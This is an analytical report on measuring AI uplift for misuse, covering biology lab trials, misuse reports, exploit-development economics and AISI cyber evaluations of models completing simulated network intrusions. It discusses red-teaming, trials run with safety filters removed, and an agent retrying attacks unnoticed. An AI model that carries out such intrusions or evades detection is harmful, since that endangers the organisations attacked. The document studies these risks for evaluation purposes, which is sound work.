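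His claim about a single other victim is probably wrong. A report presented at the trial named the ticket site StubHub and the review site Angie's List among the companies the two had hacked, and the affidavit says that they attacked several more after Uber paid. Lack of time also explains little of why they used so few credentials, since a grand jury didn't indict them until August 2018, some 20 months after the payment. But if the figure of 100,000 sets of credentials is about right, using even 50 of them would have left 99.95% unused.

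A bigger problem is deciding what counts as an opportunity. Britain's data protection regulator found that the hackers had identified the GitHub passwords of 12 Uber employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*, so a dozen credentials led to one company. Once in GitHub, the two still had to find a working key to Uber's stored data. Mereacre testified that they were "struck" when the key worked, since most companies change their keys regularly, Courthouse News reported. Many of the 100,000 credentials probably could not have led to a break-in, so counting each one as a break-in that never happened would greatly exaggerate the barrier.

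Criminals may also start to use opportunities they once left unused. Between February and October 2024, Connor Moucka and his accomplices used stolen logins to take data belonging to at least 165 customers of the cloud company Snowflake, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They looked for accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. All the victims used the same provider, so the group could presumably repeat one method many times. In 2016, criminals used only a handful of the logins they stole, but assuming the same in 2024 would have been badly wrong.

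### Combining the measures

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, offer a way to put such figures together. They wanted to know whether the greater danger of a biological attack comes from the many people with few resources or from the few organisations with a lot. In their model, an actor who intends an attack must pass every one of a series of steps. The expected number of successes is

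*E = A × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

where *A* is the number of actors with the intent and each *p* is the chance of passing one of the *n* steps.

Actors in the model differ in power, which includes money and skill. The number of actors falls steeply as power rises, following a power law. An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs quickly in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

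In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 hobbyists each have a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack, and one state laboratory has a 90% chance. If the attack takes one step, the expected number of successes is 100 for the hobbyists and 0.9 for the state. With three steps, it is 1 and 0.73. With four, it is 0.1 and 0.66, so the state is the likelier source despite being outnumbered a thousand to one. This agrees with Sandberg and Nelson's result that a powerful actor is the likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, and that weaker actors can quickly overtake it as the number of steps falls.

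Removing a step therefore helps weaker actors far more than stronger ones. In the example, it multiplies the hobbyists' successes by ten and the state's by only about 1.1. If AI made one step trivial for everybody, most of the extra danger would come from people who previously had almost no chance.

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. Montague (2023) emphasizes Sandberg and Nelson's caveat that one step far harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. Montague also describes them as arguing that weak actors together represent most of the danger, but in their model this is true only if the chain of steps is short. Nelson has since warned against concentrating on lone individuals. She and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that this focus leaves states and terrorist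 groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

The formula also shows how the measures fit together. The number of capable people gives the chance of passing the step that takes skill, and failure records give the chances of passing later steps. Avoiding exposure while seeking help is a separate step. Prices and unused opportunities are harder to fit in, but they provide a check on the formula's results. If it predicts hundreds of attacks a year on targets that hardly anyone attacks, at least one of its inputs is wrong.

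### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A population of 1,000,000 includes 1,000 experts who could cause some harm and 100 people who want to cause it. If experts are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, the expected number of people with both the expertise and the motive is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. About one in ten populations of this size would contain such a person. If experts are a tenth as likely to have the motive, the expected number falls to 0.01.

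Now suppose AI gives the skill to 5% of the people with the motive. Then 5 people have both, ignoring the fraction of a person who already did. That is 50 times as many as before in one case and 500 times as many in the other.

Now suppose the task also includes a physical step that AI does not help with, such as building something by hand. Experts complete this step 20% of the time and novices 2%.

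| | Experts as likely as others to have the motive | Experts ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| People with skill and motive before AI | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Novices with skill and motive after AI | 5 | 5 |
| Rise | 50 times | 500 times |
| Expected successes before AI, with the physical step | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Expected successes by novices after AI, with the physical step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise | 5 times | 50 times |

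The physical step makes both rises ten times smaller because novices are ten times worse at it than experts. If everyone had the same 2% chance of completing it, far fewer attacks would succeed in total, but AI would still multiply them by 50 or 500. So a remaining barrier can keep the absolute danger low, but it reduces the multiple only if it is harder for novices than for experts.

A second physical step with the same odds would make the rises a hundred times smaller than with no physical steps. If experts are as likely as others to have the motive, AI-assisted novices would then produce half as many successes as the experts already did. If experts are ten times less likely to have it, the novices would still produce five times as many as the experts.

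The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI gives the skill to 5% of the people with the motive. If the share were only 1%, every rise in the table would be a fifth as large. Only trials of AI assistance can measure that share.

### What the formula hides

Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that people who pass one step are no more or less likely than others to pass the next. Suppose 10% of people can pass each of two steps. If the abilities are unrelated, 1% can pass both, but if the same people have both abilities, 10% can. Training tends to produce people with both abilities, because a good chemist is usually good at more than one part of chemistry. The formula still works if each *p* is measured only among people who have passed the earlier steps, but investigators often measure each step on a separate group.

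AI could make success at one step more closely related to success at the others. Someone who gets useful help from a model with one step will probably get useful help with the next, so estimates of success that treat the steps as unrelated may be too low. But if the model makes the same mistake for everybody, thousands of people may fail at the same step.

The formula also covers only one route, while real attackers change routes. Mereacre testified that he and Glover had not set out to hack any particular company. If Uber had changed its keys, they could have tried the next name on the list. With a 1% chance against each target, someone who tries 200 of them has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A low estimate for a single target can therefore be misleading when the attacker will accept any target.

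Sometimes the victim helps an attacker past a step. To collect his money from Uber, Mereacre needed an account with the firm that handled its rewards, but the firm rejected him because he had used a false name and a false social security number. According to the affidavit filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Uber found a way around the requirements and paid him. The requirements had kept him from collecting the money until Uber decided that secrecy was more important.

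Finally, every input comes from attempts that somebody noticed, and there are very few of those for the worst harms. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify. A short record proves little, even if every attempt in it failed. If attempts succeeded 25% of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten in a row all failed, so an investigator who knows of only ten attempts, all failures, can't confidently rule out a success rate that high.

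Missing cases usually distort a comparison over time less than they distort a total. If the authorities notice half of all attempts both before and after people start using AI, the measured percentage rise will be correct even though both totals are too low. But plotters who use AI need help from fewer outsiders, so the authorities would probably notice a smaller share of attempts than before, and the measured rise would be too small.

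## How to measure what AI adds

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. A third joined them the next year. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give them a hint. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons, and expected it to last a year, but it took three. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government records, a veteran weapons designer told the physicists afterwards that their weapon would have worked.

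Published knowledge was therefore enough for these three. The same designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the weapon, and fissile material remains the biggest barrier to building one. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much any particular source of information helped.

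*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides research on the misuse of AI into three stages. Researchers first find out whether a system can do a harmful thing at all (*plausibility*). They then measure how well it does it, including whether it beats the tools people already have (*performance*). Finally, they look for people who use it that way (*observed use*). The Nth Country Experiment was a plausibility test of open literature. Uplift belongs to the performance stage and is much harder to measure.

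### Plausibility

Testers usually establish plausibility by red-teaming, or trying to get harmful results out of a system as a hostile user would. One success is enough, and Goldstein and Sastry would also accept success at a harmless task that closely resembles the harmful one. Developers can do this fairly quickly and before they release a model.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better-worded request, extra software or a second attempt, and testers can't try everything. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, in which testers treat the misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough that such improvements could let it succeed. Testers who work for the model's developer may know best how to get the most out of it, but they have a reason to play down risks if they think their employer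 wants to release it.

A plausibility test settles little about what AI adds. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the students hadn't compared the chatbot with a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry write that later studies that did make such comparisons found less clear-cut results.

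### Testing models on their own

The simplest way to measure a model's performance is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests longer tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on them. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which successfully assembled pieces of DNA in a real laboratory.

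Such exams were most useful while models did badly on them. If a model knew less than the experts, a developer had some reason to think it couldn't turn a novice into an expert. Now that models outscore experts, METR argues, developers can no longer learn enough from exams alone. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers. Experts write the questions in technical terms that a novice wouldn't know to use, and a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

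### Designing a trial with people

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It was the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory, where earlier studies had ten participants or fewer. Its design involved choices that anyone running such a trial has to make.

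The first was *who counts as a novice*. The trial enrolled 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some of the theory. An average member of the public would probably have found the tasks harder. Prior experience of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, although the researchers could check this on only one task.

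*What the comparison group may use* matters at least as much. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email or message anyone. These rules suit a novice who can't risk telling an outsider about a plan, but not one who has a friend in a laboratory who would help.

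*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a different comparison. The company asked novices to plan hazardous biological work on paper, giving some its new model, Beam, and others an existing model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. But if the two groups do equally well, both models might still help novices far more than a search engine does. Small increases can also add up. If five developers in turn each find their new model only 20% more helpful than the previous one, every increase looks small, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as helpful as the one they started from (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49).

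Researchers use the word "uplift" for both kinds of comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term, partly because the term doesn't specify the study's design or the quantity researchers are estimating. Readers need to know what the comparison group had before they can interpret an uplift figure.

Trials also differ in how they treat safeguards. Active Site used models without their safety filters, so its trial measured what AI could contribute if the safeguards failed. A trial with the filters on would measure the model and its safeguards together. The result would be closer to what an ordinary user gets, but it would go out of date as soon as somebody found a way around the safeguards.

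Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they need *safe tasks that require similar skills*. Active Site's participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured out small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a modified virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measured RNA. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had them choose materials from a list that included some useless ones.

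Like any stand-in, the trial's tasks left out parts of the real work. The participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't show whether a novice could have set one up or bought the supplies. They also did each task separately, rather than carrying one piece of work through from beginning to end.

Finally, researchers should *choose the main outcome before they see any results*, or they may be tempted to pick whichever one looks interesting. Active Site registered its choice in advance, counting a participant as successful if they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each had come from.

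### What the laboratory trial found

Hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *p* = 0.059 |
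| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *p* = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

*p* is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large in favour of AI if AI made no difference. Only the result for regular attenders was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and one such result among several comparisons is weak evidence. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards to get more information from the few successes. The model gives a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all with a typical task.

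Other measures also tended to favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the last step of assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

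Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

It would be wrong to conclude that AI made no difference. The interval for the main outcome runs from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial was too small to narrow this down, and a standard approximation shows why. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

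*n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

people, where *p₁* is the success rate without AI and *p₂* the rate with it. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula then gives about 73 people per group, close to the number they recruited. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. To detect a doubling from that level, to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people in each group.

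The tasks were harder than experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected. They had forecast success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Growing cells, however, was easier than the researchers had expected. They had thought it would depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

That finding gives some support to *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The paper argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as a protection, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The results on the trial's other core tasks count against this argument, since few people in either group completed all three.

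According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, so they evidently didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who are already skilled, or if novices would still face other barriers.

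### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the result is that AI can tell people what to do but can't give them manual skill. The original figures for the DNA task seemed to support this, because most people appeared to have a sound plan and then fail at the lab work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the assembly.

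Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Working with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (about 41%) succeeded, compared with a success rate of 21% on the original count.

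Participants could have chosen the pieces using only a computer, and the models often got this choice wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled poorly worded questions much worse. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

This is a good reason to stop treating the 2025 result as a measure of what novices could do with current AI, but it doesn't measure the new uplift. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know how many of those with a faulty plan would have made some other mistake. The 29 with a workable plan may also have been more careful in general, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right advice.

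### Why computer-based trials find more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices used a computer to work on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task, either with AI or without it.

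AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably makes the novices with AI look better than they should. But the difference between the two groups of novices doesn't depend on the experts' scores.

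This study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, but newer models can't explain the gap because participants in both studies used many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. One obvious difference is that Zhang's participants did no hands-on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory.

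This can't be the whole explanation, because the notebooks show that many of the failures in the laboratory began with a wrong choice made on a computer. The length of the task may also matter. Unlike an exam question, which needs one right answer, assembling DNA takes a chain of right decisions, and one bad piece of advice near the start can waste weeks. In Zhang's study, AI improved results on every set of tasks except a long virology project, on which participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. However, the researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, which removed much of what AI could have contributed, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

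Part of the gap also comes from arithmetic, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Since 55.3% of the laboratory participants succeeded at growing cells without AI, AI could have made them at most 1.8 times as successful. If only 5% of answers are right without AI, the rate could rise twentyfold. Ratios from tasks of very different difficulty therefore shouldn't be compared directly, and it helps to look at the change in percentage points too. AI added about 12 points in Zhang's study and 13.5 points in the cell-growing task, although the second figure is far less certain.

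Models working alone often did better than novices who had their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and some probably replaced good answers with their own worse ones. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general exam on which assisted novices beat every model. However, a few participants had found some of its questions online.

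These results are relevant to agents that carry out a task themselves. A trial in which people chat with a model measures both the model's ability and the person's skill at using it. If an agent can do a whole step on a computer, the person's poor questions and bad judgement matter less, and the model's score when tested alone becomes a better guide to what AI adds. Somebody still has to do the work at the laboratory bench, so a trial with people remains the better guide there.

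### Trials and the pace of new models

While Active Site's trial was running, developers released four new leading models. The organisers gave participants some of them as they came out, which kept the trial realistic but meant that its result can't be attributed to any single model. They published the result in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models.

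METR's account of the trial, written by one of the trial's co-authors, explains why such work is slow. Four people spent more than a year on the trial because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Money was less of a problem, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of the cost of one widely used biology exam.

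METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and giving each new model exams in between. The trials would be used to check what the exam scores mean. This would work only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is possible when a company runs the model on its own computers but not when it has released an open-weight model, because people already have copies.

Developers' own trials are faster but usually much smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier ones had about 8 to 10 participants. Even so, they can affect decisions. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found enough uplift in planning a biological weapon to contribute to stricter safeguards for that model. Reflection's 2026 trial of Beam was also small, and the company acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features they thought necessary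 for success, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Almost all of this work concerns novices. METR points out that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. But the people closest to being able to cause serious harm may be trained scientists who lack one particular skill, so a trial that finds little uplift for undergraduates provides little reassurance about a skilled team.

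### Observed use

Trials can't show who will try to misuse AI, or for what. Goldstein and Sastry cite US government analysts in the 1980s, who worried that the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption source code became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing. To avoid such mistakes, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who actually uses a system, for what and how often.

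The main public sources are reports by AI companies about users they have caught. Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of several earlier cases, covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. It is good evidence that particular people attempted particular things with Claude, but not of how common such attempts are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and states that they aren't typical.

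The company also sees only its own users. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home will never appear in a report of this kind, and someone whom Anthropic bans may move to a competitor. Among its own users, the company sees only those it detects, and careful people are presumably harder to detect. Suppose 100 careless and 20 careful people misuse a service, and the company catches 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. It will know of 60 careless people and two careful ones, so careful people will make up about 3% of the known cases, although they are about 17% of all cases. If the company publishes only its most striking cases, the published sample may instead overrepresent sophisticated users. A reader can't tell how far the two distortions cancel out, and collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't help.

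The cases also lack a comparison group, which makes uplift hard to judge. One group in Anthropic's report included two Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to look for unknown software flaws. One of them had already interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so this was not a clear case of novices doing expert work. An attempt also doesn't prove that the model was useful. WDBO reported that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

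Anthropic tries to assess uplift in the hacking cases it examines, which it defines as the boost AI gives to someone's capability, or how much more harm the person caused with AI than they would have without it. These are different quantities. An intelligence service might do much more harm with AI because it can attack more targets, even if it gains no new abilities.

Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast an operation moves, and scale is how much it covers. Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but it seems to mean how far AI extends the expertise that people can draw on. The division is useful because the three affect different parts of the expertise barrier. Greater depth lets people do what they couldn't do before, so it matters most where few people have a skill. Greater speed and scale make skilled work cheaper, so they matter most where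 the cost of experts' time protected small targets.

Each of the three still needs a baseline. Anthropic judges that several of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. Its investigators have seen more such cases than most people and may well be right, but their judgment is an expert opinion rather than a measurement.

Investigators could better measure what AI adds by comparing the same group's attacks before and after it began to use AI. The criminal collective ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic describes a break-in in which suspected affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours. If records showed that the collective's earlier break-ins took weeks to get that far, most of the speed would be new, but if they took a day, AI would have changed much less than it appears. Investigators would also have to allow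 for changes in the group's membership, its other tools and its victims' defences.

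## Exploit development

Comparing attacks before and after AI requires good records from before AI, and some exist for exploit development. A *vulnerability* is a security flaw in software, and an *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit used to take rare skill. Someone had to understand exactly how the program failed, find a way to control the failure, and make the exploit work reliably on computers they had never seen.

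A private group of exploit developers let analysts at the think tank RAND study 207 exploits written between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws that the public doesn't yet know about. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) calls the group BUSBY and suggests that its collection resembles what a sophisticated government might own.

### What an exploit used to cost

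Once BUSBY's researchers had found a flaw, they typically took 22 days to write a working exploit, though the times ranged from one day to 955. Other developers told RAND that finding a suitable flaw took about a month on average. RAND assumed a salary of $150,000 and overheads of 40%, which comes to about $805 per working day. Finding the flaw took about 21.5 working days and writing the exploit 15.7, so the labour cost was

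*(21.5 + 15.7) × $805 ≈ $30,000*

That is a minimum, because it leaves out searches that found nothing. Another team told RAND that each of its researchers finished about four exploits a year. At $210,000 a year per researcher for salary and overheads, each exploit would have cost about $52,500. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000.

Ability varied widely even among these specialists. Three of BUSBY's 21 researchers wrote 92 (45%) of the 204 exploits that RAND lists by author. The list is incomplete because the group held back some exploits that were still in use.

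Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. RAND estimated a constant rate of 0.145 public discoveries per exploit per year, which implies an average life of about 6.9 years (1 ÷ 0.145). Either the flaws were very hard to find or there were so many that two searchers seldom found the same one. If AI made outsiders five times as likely to find and publish each flaw, the average life would fall to about 17 months, and the exploits that governments and criminals already hold would lose value much faster.

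The shortage of experts did not stop well-funded attackers. RAND concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. The shortage protected only the people and organisations that no well-funded attacker wanted to use an exploit against.

### Where the experts looked

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues that AI ends this protection. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), he recalls that the best exploit developers used to learn an extraordinary amount about how computers draw fonts. This knowledge helped them break into web browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets, but nobody made that kind of effort to break into a printer.

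Few skilled attackers therefore targeted routers, printers or the systems of regional banks and hospitals, even though these stayed weak. Breaking into one might earn a criminal a ransom, but a reliable browser exploit was worth far more. Ptacek argues that every company's security planning came to depend on this difference in value.

In an invented example, a browser exploit takes an expert three months and earns $300,000, while a printer exploit takes one month and earns $40,000. The printer exploit would be profitable, since a month of the expert's time costs $17,500 on RAND's assumptions. But browser exploits earn $100,000 a month, so the expert works only on those. In Florêncio and Herley's account of mass attacks, criminals ignored opportunities that would have lost them money. Ptacek's argument also covers profitable opportunities that would have earned less than the expert's other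 work. If AI can develop both exploits at once, there is no need to choose between them.

The available figures mostly fit this account. BUSBY had exploits for the products of 64 suppliers, but 119 of its 207 exploits were for Microsoft, Linux, Apple or Sun/Oracle software, and most of the other suppliers had only one or two. This pattern partly reflects what this one group's customers wanted. Prices also fit the account. According to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, the exploit broker Crowdfense lists $5 million to $7 million for the most powerful kind of iPhone exploit and much less for exploits of the devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet. Brokers' published prices may be inflated, though, since people in the trade told RAND that sellers often exaggerate them.

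Difficulty alone can't explain the neglect. RAND's interviewees usually found flaws fastest in newer, smaller or lesser-known products, where nobody had yet found the easy ones.

Defenders neglected these products too. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used font flaws. When researchers learned this, so many of them looked for more font flaws that they practically eliminated the whole class. Browsers became safer partly because so many skilled people attacked them. Hospital printers did not attract those attacks or the repairs that follow, so they now have an unusually large number of old flaws for an AI model to find.

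### Why AI might end the shortage

Ptacek thinks exploit development suits language models almost perfectly. Their training data includes a huge amount of program code and the published descriptions of every common type of flaw. An exploit either works or doesn't, so a model can check its own attempts, and it never gets bored. He says human researchers spent about 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on work he likens to solving enormous jigsaw puzzles, which AI can now do.

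Ptacek's main evidence is the work of Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic, who found 500 serious vulnerabilities with the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed them. Carlini told Ptacek that he used simple scripts rather than the array of specialised analysis tools Ptacek had expected. Ptacek thinks anyone could write these scripts in 15 minutes.

Ptacek is less worried about browsers and phones, whose makers have money, expert staff and automatic updates. Fixing a neglected device may require someone to drive to it and press a button. Attackers could start using AI against these devices much faster than owners could repair them.

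### Did exploits matter that much?

Before publishing his forecast, Ptacek showed it to experienced researchers. They all agreed about the direction, but two had reservations. A friend at a large software company pointed out that modern systems have several layers of defence, so someone who finds a flaw in a browser may still be stuck inside a sealed-off part of the computer and need further flaws to get out. This friend expected AI to make finding flaws easy while exploits stayed difficult. Ptacek and this friend disagreed mostly about how much AI agents would depend on specialised analysis tools, and Ptacek writes that he would be happy to be proved slightly wrong. Earlier in the essay, though, he argues that for an AI agent, four layers of defence are just the same problem repeated.

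Whether that is right depends on how reliably the agent gets through each layer. If it has a 90% chance at each of four layers, it will get through them all about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With a 30% chance at each layer, it will succeed less than 1% of the time. But an agent can keep trying as long as its attempts don't alert anyone.

In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho (2026) accepts the friend's point for the most advanced exploits but not for most others. Many websites have simple flaws that give attackers direct access to a company's database, and the layers of protection inside a browser or operating system don't protect against those flaws.

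The other reservation came from the person Ptacek considers the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, who expected AI to produce working exploits for everything, but only by varying known methods. Experts have never written down many of their best techniques, so a model may not be able to reproduce them. This tacit knowledge argument seems weaker here than it does for laboratory work, because a model can try thousands of variations on a computer and see at once which work. It may therefore discover a technique nobody has described. Ptacek adds that most exploits never needed such techniques, and that his own most important findings tended to be the boring ones.

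A stronger objection to his argument is that a shortage of exploits never limited most attacks. Jericho writes that most hacking doesn't need advanced vulnerabilities, and that professional testers still break into company networks with old, familiar methods. RAND had reached much the same view in 2017. Most attacks used flaws that were already public, and many began with a deceptive email that required no software flaw. Nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after researchers discovered it and the flaw it used was fixed.

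The Reformed Analyst, a security newsletter, makes a similar point about defenders. They already had more reported flaws than they could handle and struggled to decide which ones mattered and to fix them, so finding more may only add to the backlog.

Figures from 2025 support the critics. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the vulnerabilities published that year. Yet by the end of the year attackers had used only 422 of the vulnerabilities published that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Attackers therefore used at most about 4% of the vulnerabilities with known exploits, even if all 422 were among them.

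Skilled attackers may still have been scarce. VulnCheck found that much of the exploit code people had generated with AI was fake or did not work. An attacker needs some skill to tell good code from bad. Even a genuine exploit may fail on a real network, and RAND's interviewees said that success depended partly on how well the user understood the target. The critics are probably right that the need for new exploits was a minor obstacle to attacks on badly maintained systems. But a shortage of people able to carry out the rest of an attack also protected those systems, and AI can help attackers with that work too.

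### What the models can do

The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI gives models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

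In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed much better than either trend implied.

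The test had become too easy to measure their exact horizons. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process per task, to keep results comparable with those of older models. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

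AISI also built two simulated company networks to test longer attacks. Mythos Preview completed the first, which takes 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Mythos Preview also completed the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

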